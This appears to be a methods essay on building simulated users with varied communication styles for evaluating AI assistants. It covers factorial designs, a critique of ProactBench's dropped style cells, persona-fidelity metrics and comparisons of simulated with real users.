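The best available evidence on conversations with assistants comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models, without knowing which was which, on four occasions: once about anything they liked, and once each about their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. Participants sent one opening message to all four models, then continued the conversations side by side for at least two minutes.

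People's behaviour hardly varied by model, but it did vary by topic. The first finding suggests that users bring their manner to the conversation and aren't mainly reacting to the assistant. If so, evaluators could reasonably give every assistant the same simulated users with the same style instructions. But the set-up favoured this result. The opening message was identical by design, people were switching between four panels in one sitting, and all four models were versions of Llama 3.1 with different training or instructions. Users might well change their tone if an assistant served them badly, for example by giving three irrelevant replies in a row to a refund request.

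Because style varies by topic, an evaluator can't assume that a style observed in one setting will carry over to another. Someone who writes at length about their wellbeing may be curt when discussing a kettle. Any estimate of how common a style is should come from conversations about the same kind of task as the evaluation.

Neither finding settles whether individuals have a stable style. Everyone could write more about wellbeing than about politics, while the people who write the most about one also write the most about the other. Researchers could test this by measuring the length, questions and hostility of each person's messages and checking whether people rank similarly across topics. Kirk and colleagues have released about 8,500 conversations linked to the same people's earlier ones, so the comparison could span two years.

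Whether people's communication styles are stable or change with the situation would affect how evaluators interpret a gap in service more than how they measure it. If a shop's assistant handles curt messages badly and the same customers are always curt, that group gets worse service every time. If everyone is curt when in a hurry, the bad service is spread across all customers. The shop has a reason to fix the assistant in either case.

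Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant based on a profile, and these simulated users were far more alike than the real ones. An evaluator who wants variety in style should therefore ask the model for it explicitly.

### Other lists of traits

The CSI has several alternatives, and Waldherr and Muck (2011) cite repeated complaints that the field has no commonly accepted model of communication styles. The best-known older questionnaire is Robert Norton's communicator style measure from 1978, which distinguishes nine styles, including dominant, relaxed and animated. The CSI is the better starting point for text. In Norton's measure, respondents also rate how good they are at communicating, and that opinion can't easily become an instruction. Later researchers criticised the low reliability of its scales, and an animated style depends largely on gestures and facial expressions.

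Simpler models have only two dimensions, such as how assertive people are and how readily they show emotion. Two levels of each give four kinds of user, which keeps the evaluation small. But a customer who presses a claim with flattery would count as the same kind of user as one who presses it with insults.

William Gudykunst's communication styles scale, from research on cultural differences, has eight dimensions, including indirect and ambiguous communication, which the CSI mostly misses. An indirect customer might write, "I've been boiling water in a saucepan since your kettle arrived," and expect the shop to recognize this as a complaint. An assistant for customers who often hint at what they want should be tested with some simulated users who do the same, even if the other styles tested come from the CSI.

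#### Personality scores

Some simulators use personality in place of communication style. In *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), each simulated user has a score from 0 to 1 on each of the Big Five personality traits, which are also used in NVIDIA's personas. A program converts each score into an instruction at one of five levels. For instance, an agreeableness score below 0.2 becomes "competitive, skeptical, challenging". Evaluators can add other traits, such as patience or skill with technology, and can generate hundreds of users by drawing scores from a distribution.

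Five levels preserve more of the scale than a present-or-absent label, and psychologists have collected a lot of data on how personality varies in the population. But the model still has to infer how a personality would show in a message, although this inference is less indirect than inferring manner from age. In the Italian study, even the strongest correlations between a style and a personality scale were about 0.5, which leaves about three-quarters of the variation in style unexplained.

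Agarwal and colleagues report that an agent passed the same customer-support task 50% of the time with one persona and 100% with another. The experiment had only 19 conversations for 20 combinations of task and persona, so the difference could be due to a single conversation. The result illustrates how such a test works, but it doesn't show that personality matters.

#### Traits from conversation logs

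Evaluators can also start from what users do. In *Multi-trait User Simulation with Adaptive Decoding for Conversational Task Assistants*, Ferreira, Semedo and Magalhães (2024) studied conversations with Alexa assistants that guide people through tasks such as cooking. They identified eight traits and defined a measure for each. Four traits describe the user's messages. Verbosity is the average number of words, repetition is the overlap between consecutive messages, and emotion and fluency are scores from language models. The other four describe the course of the conversation: engagement (the number of turns), cooperativeness (how often the user stays on the subject), exploration (how often the user asks for more than the next step) and tolerance (how many of the assistant's mistakes the user puts up with, relative to the length of the conversation).

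Each trait has a low, neutral and high level. Ferreira and colleagues trained a separate version of a small language model for each non-neutral level, using dialogues that a program had assembled from patterns and phrases in 3,600 real conversations. To combine traits, they took a weighted average of the models' predictions for each word. If the talkative model gives "why" a 30% chance of coming next and the exploring model gives it 10%, equal weights give it 20%. The talkative model reproduced the message lengths in its training data almost exactly. A single model trained on all the traits at once was noticeably less faithful to the data when simulating talkative users.

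Definitions like these let an evaluator measure the same trait in real and simulated conversations and see how common it is. They also cover behaviour with no direct equivalent in the CSI, such as giving up after a mistake. But a list from cooking conversations may not suit a shop, and a new product has no logs. Some of the traits also depend on the assistant. A conversation may take 20 turns because the customer likes to chat or because the assistant keeps asking for the same order number, so evaluators comparing assistants can't treat the number of turns as a fixed property of the user.

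A team with transcripts could look for the six dimensions of the Communication Styles Inventory (CSI) in a few hundred real conversations. It could then drop the dimensions that readers can't reliably recognise and add common habits that the list lacks, such as hinting or losing patience after one mistake.

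## Combining style traits into a factorial design

Real customers have several traits at once, so a team that has chosen its traits still has to decide which combinations to simulate. If each trait is either present or absent, k traits give 2^k combinations, or cells, which makes 8 for three traits and 64 for all six dimensions of the CSI. Adding a middle level to each of the six would raise the total to 3^6, or 729.

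### Why test combinations at all?

For the same number of conversations, a full factorial design estimates each trait's effect more precisely than changing one trait at a time. Six traits, each present or absent, make 64 combinations, so 64 conversations cover each combination once. Half of the users are aggressive and half are not, so the estimated effect of aggression compares 32 conversations with 32, and the same is true of the other five traits. Changing one trait at a time needs only seven kinds of user, a neutral one and six who each have a single trait, but 64 conversations provide only about nine for each kind. Each estimate then compares about nine conversations with nine, and it would take 224 conversations to have 32 for each kind of user.

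Testing each trait separately would also miss interactions. In the invented kettle results, an evaluator who measured the effects of talkativeness and anxiety separately would expect 70 refunds per 100 from customers with both traits, but the figure was 50. An evaluator who leaves out a combination of traits has to assume its result instead of measuring it.

A design with n cells can estimate the overall mean and at most n − 1 effects. The 63 effects in a 64-cell design are 6 main effects, 15 interactions between two traits, and 42 interactions among three or more. Few evaluators care how a fifth trait alters the combined effect of four others, and such interactions are usually small, so it is reasonable to leave some cells out.

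### Leaving cells out on purpose

A fractional factorial design tests a planned subset of the cells. The price, according to the textbook chapter *Fractional Factorial Experiments*, is that some effects become "aliased", meaning that the results can't tell them apart. Suppose an evaluator can afford only four of the eight combinations of talkative, blunt and emotional, and picks these (the refunds are invented):

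| Talkative | Blunt | Emotional | Refunds per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 75 |
| Yes | No | No | 75 |
| No | Yes | No | 75 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 55 |

Each trait is present in two of the four tested cells and absent from the other two, but this balance isn't enough to isolate the effect of emotion. Emotional customers average 65 refunds and the others 75. Emotion might explain that difference of 10, but the results fit equally well if emotion has no effect and the assistant does badly with customers who are both talkative and blunt. Testing the other four cells could show which explanation is right.

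NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the American standards agency's engineering handbook, gives a shorthand for working out such problems in advance. Each trait has the value +1 when present and −1 when absent, and the traits are numbered 1 (talkative), 2 (blunt) and 3 (emotional). In every row of the table, the value for emotional is the product of the other two, written 3 = 12. Any trait multiplied by itself gives +1, so multiplying both sides by trait 2 gives 23 = 1, where 1 still stands for talkative. The main effect of talkativeness is therefore mixed with the interaction between bluntness and emotion. Likewise, the main effect of bluntness is mixed with the interaction between talkativeness and emotion.

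Running a larger fraction of the cells makes it easier to separate the effects that matter. With six traits, an evaluator can run 32 of the 64 cells by setting 6 = 12345. Each main effect is then mixed with a five-trait interaction, and each two-trait interaction with a four-trait one. These larger interactions are usually safe to ignore. With 16 cells, as NIST explains, the main effects are mixed only with three-trait interactions, but some two-trait interactions are mixed with each other.

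In all these designs, the evaluator chooses what to give up before running any conversations. Evaluators can also leave out cells because certain users seemed too odd to simulate, and someone must then work out what was lost. ProactBench, the most developed attempt to build an evaluation on the CSI, is a useful example.

### What ProactBench tests

ProactBench measures whether an assistant notices needs the user has implied but not stated. In one conversation, a user preparing an art installation says that the paperwork is finished and that the car still has to be loaded after work. GPT-5.5 passed by listing what to pack, including the projector and an extension cord. Qwen3.5-397B failed with a reply that praised the plan and wished the user luck.

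Besides the assistant, which sees only the conversation, the evaluation has three language-model roles. A planner decides what the user reveals in each turn and whether the next reply will count towards the score. If it will, the planner writes the scoring criteria before the assistant answers. A user agent simulates the user by turning the planner's instructions into a message that fits the assigned persona and style. A judge later gives each scored reply a pass, partial credit or a fail.

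Harfi and colleagues don't give the style description to the planner or the judge, so that a reply can't earn credit merely for matching the user's tone. But both models read the user's messages and could hardly miss a hostile one. The plan that the planner follows also contains style guidance for the user agent, so the planner still sees the style described unless its copy omits that guidance.

Harfi and colleagues generated the conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. The 16 models under test then wrote new replies only at the scored turns of those fixed transcripts. Every model therefore faces the same users, but how difficult a style is depends partly on how Gemini handled that user in earlier turns.

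### Counting the 24 styles

Harfi and colleagues kept 24 of the 64 possible combinations. The table shows all 64 and gives the number of finished dialogues for each style they kept. In each pair of numbers, the first is for users without questioningness and the second is for users with it. A dash means they dropped both versions.

| | Neither aggressive nor emotional | Aggressive | Emotional | Aggressive and emotional |
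|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the traits below | 3, 8 | 8, 13 | 11, 6 | 10, 8 |
| Expressive | 6, 11 | 9, 11 | 9, 12 | 7, 7 |
| Precise | 7, 8 | – | – | – |
| Manipulative | 10, 8 | – | – | – |
| Expressive, manipulative | 4, 6 | – | – | – |
| Precise, manipulative | 8, 8 | – | – | – |
| Expressive, precise | – | – | – | – |
| Expressive, precise, manipulative | – | – | – | – |

The stated reasons for dropping the other 40 all involve preciseness. A user who was both precise and expressive would have to be exact and loose at once. Preciseness combined with verbal aggressiveness was hard to keep natural in a short message. Combining it with emotionality would contradict the CSI, which Harfi and colleagues read as defining preciseness as a low-emotion style.

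Those three reasons explain only 28 of the 40 excluded combinations. Of the 64 possible combinations, 32 include preciseness, and the reasons exclude all of these except the four without expressiveness, aggressiveness or emotionality. The other 12 exclusions are the dashes in the "Manipulative" and "Expressive, manipulative" rows. They are all the combinations without preciseness that pair impression manipulativeness with aggressiveness or emotionality, and the published list of reasons doesn't mention either pair. A general aim of keeping styles natural and distinguishable in short conversations may explain them, but readers have to count the cells to discover this rule.

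### Are the dropped combinations incoherent?

Harfi and colleagues call the 24 kept styles "psychologically coherent", and elsewhere describe the filter as their own judgement. If two traits excluded each other, scores on their scales would have a strong negative correlation.

Ahmed and Naqvi (2015), in *Personality Traits and Communication Styles Among University Students*, published correlations between all six scales for 194 students in Pakistan. Here are the figures for the dropped pairs:

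| Dropped pair | Correlation | Share of people above average on both |
|---|---|---|
| Preciseness and expressiveness | 0.05 | 26% |
| Preciseness and aggressiveness | 0.09 | 26% |
| Preciseness and emotionality | 0.08 | 26% |
| Manipulativeness and aggressiveness | 0.34 | 31% |
| Manipulativeness and emotionality | 0.31 | 30% |

The last column assumes normally distributed scores, so unrelated traits would give 25%. The three pairs with preciseness occur about as often as they would by chance. The two pairs with manipulativeness occur more often, and have the third- and fourth-highest correlations of the 15 possible pairs. None of these figures suggests that the traits exclude each other, and Diotaiuti and colleagues cite earlier work that describes styles as combining within a person.

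The Pakistani data are not strong evidence. The scales had reliabilities of only 0.60 to 0.70, which pulls correlations towards zero. In addition, all 15 correlations are positive, perhaps because some students tended to agree with whatever they read. Only three to six of the 16 statements in each scale are worded in the opposite direction, so this habit would raise every correlation and could hide a negative one. But a mildly negative correlation would fall far short of justifying the filter. Even at −0.5, about one person in six would be above average on both traits.

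The definitions don't support the filter much better. *Examining the Moderating Effects of Work Unit Size and Task Analyzability* describes the six dimensions as traits that are always present to some degree, not as types of person. None of the four parts of preciseness is about emotion. One of them, conciseness, clashes with talkativeness, but that is only one of the four parts of expressiveness.

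Some of the clash comes from the benchmark's own instructions. In the published example, the purely expressive user is told to talk a lot and take the lead, but also to avoid logical structure, careful word choice and concision, which are the components of preciseness. Adding an instruction to be precise would contradict this, whether or not real people can be both expressive and precise.

A better defence is that a language model may be unable to play some combinations convincingly in a few words, and an evaluator learns nothing from a user who comes across as absurd. That is worth checking case by case, because some of the dropped users are easy to write within the 25 words that ProactBench allows a terse user. A precise, aggressive one could say, "The kettle does not heat. Refund my card today. Do not waste my time with questions." A manipulative, aggressive one could say, "You're clearly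 the only competent person in this shop, unlike the idiots who sent me this kettle. Refund my card." Shops surely have customers like both. The filter kept a terse flatterer, which sounds harder to play because the length rule for terse users forbids pleasantries.

### What the remaining cells can show

The top two rows of the table contain every combination of expressiveness, aggressiveness, questioningness and emotionality. These 16 cells are a complete 2^4 design, so they can separate all four main effects and all the interactions among these traits, but only for users who are neither precise nor manipulative.

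The first column contains two complete 2^3 designs. One crosses preciseness, questioningness and manipulativeness among users who aren't expressive, and the other crosses expressiveness, questioningness and manipulativeness among users who aren't precise. All three designs share the neutral user and the purely questioning one. The neutral user has three dialogues, the fewest of any style.

The 24 cells are enough to estimate 10 of the 15 two-trait interactions. The other five are the dropped pairs, and more dialogues with the same 24 styles would not make them estimable. If an assistant handles precise customers well and angry customers badly, ProactBench can't show how it handles a customer who is both precise and angry.

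Simple averages can also mislead. Suppose someone compares the 31 dialogues with precise users to the other 167. None of the precise users is aggressive, emotional or expressive, while 73 of the others are aggressive, 70 emotional and 82 expressive. If aggressiveness and emotionality each lowered the score by 10 points and preciseness had no effect, precise users would still score nearly 9 points higher than the rest. Someone could easily conclude, wrongly, that preciseness raises the score.

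A fair comparison uses only the first column and compares the 31 dialogues with precise users to the 29 with matching users who are neither precise nor expressive. It leaves out the other 138 dialogues, and the result applies only to terse users who are neither aggressive nor emotional. Manipulativeness needs similar care, because no manipulative user is aggressive or emotional either. Questioningness is the exception, because the filter kept each combination of the other traits both with and without it, so a simple average over the cells is balanced.

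Harfi and colleagues avoid the mistake. They compare models across whole styles and say explicitly that they don't claim any CSI trait caused the differences they measured. Others who download the dialogues and sort them by trait could still make the mistake.

### Length, disclosure and scenarios

Even within the complete grids, some differences between cells have nothing to do with the traits on the label.

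Expressive users must write 40 to 100 words per message, and all other users 5 to 25. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) calls factors that vary together like this "completely confounded". If expressive users score differently, the cause could be their jokes, their habit of taking the lead, or the length of their messages. Precise users are always terse, so no user in the benchmark writes long, well-organised messages.

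Terse users also disclose clues more slowly. A language model that knew the style planned in advance when the user would reveal each clue and when the scored turns would come. Harfi and colleagues argue that this affects the rhythm of the conversation but not the criteria, which depend only on the clues revealed so far. But if style influences which clues the user has revealed by turn five, it also influences what can be included in the criteria at that turn. Two users with the same goal but different styles may therefore face tests of different difficulty, even if the way they talk does not affect the assistant.

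The styles are also hard to compare because they were tested on different scenarios. A scenario is the situation behind a dialogue, such as preparing for a meeting with a store manager. Each of the 25 scenarios was paired with only 10 of the 24 styles, apparently at random, so any two styles would have shared about four scenarios on average. Random pairing doesn't favour any style in advance, but each style has only about eight finished dialogues, so a gap between emotional and aggressive users may exist partly because one group happened to get easier scenarios.

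### From 250 dialogues to 198

Pairing each of the 25 scenarios with 10 styles produced 250 plans. Gemini 2.5 Pro audited them, approved 210 and marked 40 as needing refinement. Three approved plans failed because of technical errors such as malformed references. Nine more failed during the conversations because the planner or the user agent broke its rules, which left 198. Among these, any two styles share only two or three scenarios on average.

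Losses like these can bias a comparison if they depend on the style. The audit checked whether each plan was compatible with its style, so plans with awkward styles might have failed more often, leaving the cases in which the style caused the least trouble. There is no sign of this in the final counts, which range from 3 to 13 dialogues per style. Their standard deviation of 2.4 is almost exactly what random pairing and random losses would produce. But with so few dialogues per style, a moderate bias could go unnoticed. The release includes every plan with its audit decision, so anyone can check the rejections by style.

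The losses clearly depended on the subject. Each of five areas of life began with 50 plans, and travel lost 17 while work lost 4. Harfi and colleagues explain that travel questions more often need live information that the assistant can't look up. A style paired with many travel scenarios would have lost more dialogues for that reason alone.

None of the 40 rejected plans was marked as a failure, and the auditor's instructions called for specific refinements when the scoring criteria were unclear. Revising and re-auditing these plans would have kept the design more complete than dropping them.

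### Better ways to spend the same conversations

The simplest repair is to use fewer traits and cross them fully. Three traits make eight cells, and running all 25 scenarios in each cell takes 200 conversations, almost the same number as ProactBench ended up with. These are the main options with 25 scenarios:

| Design | Cells | Conversations | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 traits, full | 8 | 200 | All effects |
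| 4 traits, half | 8 | 200 | Main effects, but two-trait interactions are mixed in pairs |
| 4 traits, full | 16 | 400 | All effects |
| 6 traits, quarter | 16 | 400 | Main effects, but some two-trait interactions are mixed together |
| 6 traits, half | 32 | 800 | Main effects and all two-trait interactions |
| 6 traits, full | 64 | 1,600 | All effects |

The entries for fractions assume that interactions among three or more traits are negligible. An evaluator who starts with half of a design and gets a puzzling result can run the other half later, if the models behind the simulated user and the assistant haven't changed.

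A planned half of the six-trait design, chosen by the rule described earlier, would need 20 of the 40 combinations that ProactBench dropped. If some of these prove unplayable, an evaluator can have software choose a good set from the remaining combinations. *Fractional Factorial Designs*, a teaching page from the statistical software maker JMP, recommends such algorithmic designs because they are flexible about the number of runs and the effects to estimate. But no software can estimate how two traits interact if no user has both, so a shop that cares about customers who are both precise and angry has to simulate some.

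Length should be a separate factor, because an expressive customer can be brief ("Hiya! Kettle's a lovely ornament, won't heat a drop. Money back on my card?") and a precise one can fill 60 words with dates, an order number and a numbered account of what went wrong. Crossing message length with expressiveness shows which of the two matters, although "expressive" then means only joking, informal and inclined to lead, since the length factor covers talkativeness. A model should also write one disclosure plan per scenario, before anyone assigns a style. Terse users could follow the same plan as the others, because ProactBench already limits every message to one main clue. Sharing a plan makes terse users a little less realistic, so an evaluator who cares about slow disclosure should vary it separately too.

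Finally, every scenario should appear in every cell, so that an unusually hard scenario lowers the scores in all cells equally. Doing this for ProactBench's 24 styles would take 600 dialogues, about three times as many as it has. At the prices Harfi and colleagues paid in April 2026, generating them would cost roughly $240 to $360, and scoring 16 models would cost another $900 to $1,500.

A smaller budget still allows a balanced design. The 16 combinations of expressiveness, aggressiveness, questioningness and emotionality divide into eight with an even number of traits present and eight with an odd number. If half of the scenarios get the even set and half get the odd set, each trait is present in four of every scenario's eight conversations. Only the four-trait interaction is confounded with the difference between the two groups of scenarios, and few evaluators would need to estimate it.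 With 26 scenarios, this takes 208 conversations, ten more than ProactBench contains.

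## Checking that simulated users talk as specified

A design can have conversations in every cell and still fail if the simulated users in different cells all write alike. Before trusting the scores, an evaluator needs to check from the transcripts whether the simulated users follow their instructions, can be told apart, and resemble real people.

### Three questions and a test for each

Suppose one simulated kettle customer is told to hedge a lot ("maybe", "I think") and another is told never to hedge. The evaluator can count the hedges in each transcript to check whether the two follow their instructions. To check whether they can be told apart, the evaluator can remove the labels and see whether two transcripts from the same customer are more alike than two from different customers. To check whether they are realistic, the evaluator needs transcripts of real people with similar requests,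 and can then compare message length, the number of typing errors, or how soon people give their order number.

Passing one test doesn't imply passing the others. If a programmer accidentally swapped the two sets of instructions, the customers would be easy to tell apart and might sound real, but each would talk in the opposite style to its label. A customer who put "maybe" in every sentence would follow instructions and be distinctive, but wouldn't sound like a real person. Eight copies of one convincing customer would each seem real, but they couldn't be used to measure differences between users.

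Simulated users can be realistic in some ways but not others. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, a 2026 study of people solving board puzzles with an assistant, showed simulated participants 14 messages from real ones. This raised their similarity in style from 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 is the maximum. They still quoted exact board positions and did several things in one message more often than real participants did. *UXBench Pro* (2026) scores style, content and feedback separately for this reason.

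### Labels against stated rates

*Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest direct comparison of two ways to write a persona. It uses two versions of each of eight personas, including an anxious inquirer, a busy multitasker, a frustrated complainer and a vague storyteller.

The first version describes the customer's character. For example, it calls the anxious inquirer "hesitant" and "apologetic" and gives some sample phrases. The second version specifies the customer's behaviour by setting eight features to none, low, medium or high: questions, message length, hedging, politeness, fillers such as "um", words in capitals, internet abbreviations such as "lol", and how positive or negative the wording is. It also includes rules to stop the model from slipping back into talking like a helpful assistant.

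The simulated customers talked to five customer-service agents, for property, healthcare, farming, cars and technical support. Every persona went through the same five scenarios with each agent. Nine models played the customers, and one of them ran at two levels of reasoning effort, which made ten simulators. One of the models spoke instead of writing. The experiment produced 4,103 usable conversations.

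#### Measuring whether users are distinguishable

Konnelly and colleagues adapted a method for identifying authors. For each conversation, a program counts the sequences of two to four characters in the customer's messages, giving more weight to those that are rare in other conversations. Two conversations are similar if their weighted counts have similar proportions. The score is the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a pair of conversations with the same persona is more similar than a pair with different personas. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

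Two conversations with an anxious customer and two with a busy one form two same-persona pairs and four mixed pairs. The same-persona pairs might have similarities of 0.60 and 0.35, and the mixed pairs 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. Matching each same-persona pair against each mixed pair gives eight comparisons. The 0.60 is higher in all four of its comparisons and the 0.35 in two, so the AUC is 6/8, or 0.75.

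#### Measuring whether users follow instructions

For this they used Kendall's τ_b (tau-b), which measures how well two rankings agree. Here it compares the levels that the instructions specify with the rates in the transcripts:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((n − t₁)(n − t₂))

C is the number of pairs of personas in the right order, D is the number in the wrong order, and n is the total number of pairs. The terms t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of pairs tied on specified level and on measured rate, respectively.

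Suppose four simulated customers are told to hedge at the levels none, low, high and high, and they actually use 1, 4, 3 and 6 hedges per 100 words. Four of the six pairs are in the right order. One is in the wrong order, because the "low" customer hedged more than one of the "high" ones, and one is tied, because both customers were assigned "high". This gives τ_b = (4 − 1)/√(5 × 6), or 0.55. If all five untied pairs were in the right order, τ_b would be 0.91, because the tie keeps it below 1. Only the order matters, so the score would be the same if the last customer used 60 hedges per 100 words.

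### Which models responded to the rates

The table shows averages over the five agents. The τ_b for the voice model leaves out capitals and internet abbreviations, which speech can't convey.

| Simulator | AUC, labels | AUC, rates | τ_b, labels | τ_b, rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o Realtime (voice) | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
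| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, low effort | 0.41 | 0.42 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high effort | 0.48 | 0.48 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.40 | 0.43 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

Stated rates improved both scores for all six OpenAI and Anthropic simulators but barely changed them for the four from Google. General ability did not predict the scores well, since the small Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to Claude Opus 5. The Google simulators scored exactly zero for fillers and internet abbreviations with both versions, which suggests they never wrote any. A technical fault, such as a persona that never reached the model, could also produce scores that barely change, so an evaluator who sees this should rule out a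 fault first.

Indistinguishable personas should score an AUC of 0.5. The AUCs below 0.5 are probably due to the choice of pairs. Each persona went through each scenario once, so two conversations with the same persona always came from different scenarios. But a fifth of the pairs with different personas shared a scenario, including its names, dates and other details. If a shared scenario always made a pair more similar, indistinguishable personas would score 0.4. Topic cancels out only if the evaluator compares conversations from different scenarios, though Konnelly and colleagues argue that it cancels out because every persona had the same scenarios. Indistinguishable personas would therefore probably score below 0.5 with the other models too.

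The rates helped most with habits that a polite assistant lacks. For GPT-5 mini, τ_b rose from 0 to 0.84 for internet abbreviations and from 0.07 to 0.68 for hedging, but only from 0.60 to 0.74 for politeness. Questions were hard to control, and no model scored above 0.44 for them. This may be because the task largely determines what a customer has to ask. Questioningness, one of the six CSI dimensions, may therefore be hard to vary.

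Personas defined by what they leave out of their messages were the hardest to recognise. With every simulator, the busy multitasker's and the tech-savvy expert's conversations were each less similar to one another than to those of the other personas. Short messages may give the program too little to work with. If so, the program would be a weak test for a benchmark like ProactBench, where 14 of the 24 styles Harfi and colleagues kept are terse. The social chatterbox and the vague storyteller were talkative, but with most models they sounded like the same person.

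The rates don't account for all of the gain. When Konnelly and colleagues removed the rules of conduct from GPT-5 mini's personas, the remaining instructions still produced 70% of the gain in τ_b but only a third of the gain in AUC.

#### What the comparison leaves open

The baseline personas are customer archetypes such as "apologetic", which already describe how a person talks. The study therefore can't show how stated rates would compare with a purely demographic persona, such as "a woman of 64". The τ_b comparison also favours the rates, because personas with stated rates set a level for every feature tested. The label version of the anxious inquirer sets levels for questions and conciseness, but not for hedging, politeness or fillers. The AUC is fairer in this respect. The study was a pilot with five conversations per persona and agent, and the confidence intervals for individual agents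 overlap.

The simulated customers followed the specified rates, but this didn't make them sound natural. They often expressed politeness with the same "Thank you so much!" and hesitation with an "um" at the start of a sentence. A program that counts polite phrases and fillers scores both as fully correct.

### Comparing simulated users with real people

Konnelly and colleagues had no real customers for comparison. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, in which people sought help with a mathematics problem or a document. GPT-4o then simulated these people on the same tasks. When it knew only the task and reasoned before each message, it wrote about 90 words per message to the mathematics tutor, while real people wrote about 16. When it had a profile of how the person interacts, including a range for message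 length, it wrote about 24.

Dou and colleagues also tested whether simulated users lead to the same judgement of the assistants as real users do. For each task, they divided the conversations into 27 groups by assistant and by either difficulty or document type. People rated their own conversations, and GPT-4o rated the simulated ones. In tutoring, the rank correlation between the two sets of group averages rose from 0.61 without a user profile to 0.77 with the best profile. In document writing, it rose from 0.55 to 0.70.

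The best profile for tutoring covered only interaction style, such as how the person asks for clarification and gives feedback. Writing style alone, such as grammar and punctuation, made little difference. This supports working on what simulated users do in a conversation before refining how they write. Simulated users with fuller profiles followed fewer of the interaction-style instructions, which might also happen with a persona that sets all six CSI dimensions at once.

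These correlations are probably higher than an evaluator should expect with invented customers, because GPT-4o derived each profile from the same conversation that the simulated user then imitated.

#### Easier customers

Simulated users can also be unrealistic as a group even when each one seems plausible. Liu, Yun and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026). Their framework, realsim, matches about 1,000 real conversations from 16 subject areas with simulated conversations about the same tasks. They tested seven simulators: three general models with two kinds of persona each, and UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages.

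The simulated users were generally easier to deal with than real users. They volunteered more background, gave more positive feedback and mostly made fewer grammar and spelling mistakes. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while the six simulators based on general models averaged between 309 and 2,102. Liu and colleagues conclude that evaluations with these simulated users may be too optimistic. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much the assistant's score would change.

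A more specific persona made the oversharing worse. The difference between real and simulated users was scored by the kinds of personal information they mentioned, with 0 meaning no difference. For GPT-5.2, the score rose from 58.0 with the persona "a human user" to 91.5 with personas such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. This may be because the model tends to use every detail in the persona.

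UserLM was closer to real users on most measures, but some of the test conversations came from the collection it was trained on. Other results also favour trained simulators. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports scores of 94.0 for its trained simulator and 80.6 for Claude Opus 5 on a different index of similarity to real users. But a trained simulator must also accept a persona and maintain it, and Konnelly and colleagues abandoned plans to test UserLM because it was too unstable.

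#### The right ranking from the wrong people

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues gave each of their 530 participants a simulated twin, played by GPT-4o from that person's profile. The twins held their own conversations with the same four models and, as a group, ranked them in the same order as the participants did. But individual twins were poor substitutes, choosing the same favourite as their human counterparts in 32.3% of trials, when guessing would give 25%. By comparison, when people both rated and ranked the same conversations, their favourites under the two methods matched 68.8% of the time.

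This might satisfy an evaluator who only wants the average ranking. Someone comparing kinds of users needs to know which assistant serves each kind well, and the twins were little help with that. The shop study by Seshadri and colleagues had a similar problem, with poorer predictions for AAVE speakers.

Some of the twins' preferences had nothing to do with the person they played. The twins ranked the first model in the list best 44.9% of the time and the last one best 7.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% and 28.6% for real people. Random ordering kept this from distorting the overall ranking.

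The twins also wrote less naturally than real people, averaging 2.27 on a ten-point scale scored by a language model, compared with 7.28 for people. They flattered the models more and often repeated phrases from their profiles. The models gave more sycophantic and opinionated replies to twins than to people, so an unrealistic user can change the behaviour the evaluator is trying to measure. Kirk and colleagues point out that GPT-4o with a written profile is a fairly simple simulator and that newer methods may do better.

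### When one instruction changes several traits

Trait leakage occurs when an instruction to adopt one style also changes others. Ren and colleagues, for instance, found that a simulated user's appetite for risk affected its choice of phone case. According to *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026), researchers generally design simulators for testing recommendation systems as if traits were independent, and few check whether they are.

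Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, measured leakage among 12 styles common in prompts, such as concise, friendly, polite and curious. Three models wrote replies in each style, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, compared every reply with an unstyled one on all 12 styles. It judged replies written to be concise more expert than the unstyled ones in only 25.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect.

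Asking for both styles can restore the weakened one, but it can also undo the original instruction. With Llama 3 8B, adding "expert" to "concise" raised the figure for expertise from 28.1% to 70.9% but lowered the one for conciseness from 81.2% to 48.2%, so the replies were no longer more concise than unstyled ones. Adding "helpful" to "efficient" also weakened efficiency. The original style held up in the other three pairs that Cho and colleagues tried to repair.

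These experiments styled the assistant, not the user, and used single replies from fairly small models, so the exact figures won't carry over to simulated customers. But a simulated customer is also a language model following a style instruction, so it is reasonable to expect leakage. Some leakage is realistic, because some traits go together in real people. It becomes a problem when the evaluator wants to know which trait caused a difference in the results.

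#### A cell that exists only on paper

Suppose an evaluator crosses preciseness with emotionality. The assistant loses one refund per 100 for every 10% of messages in which the customer expresses worry, and preciseness has no effect on it at all. Emotional customers express worry in 80% of their messages. When they also have an instruction to be precise, it suppresses most of the worry, leaving 20%. The invented results are:

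| Instruction | Messages expressing worry | Refunds per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 80 |
| Precise | 0% | 80 |
| Emotional | 80% | 72 |
| Precise and emotional | 20% | 78 |

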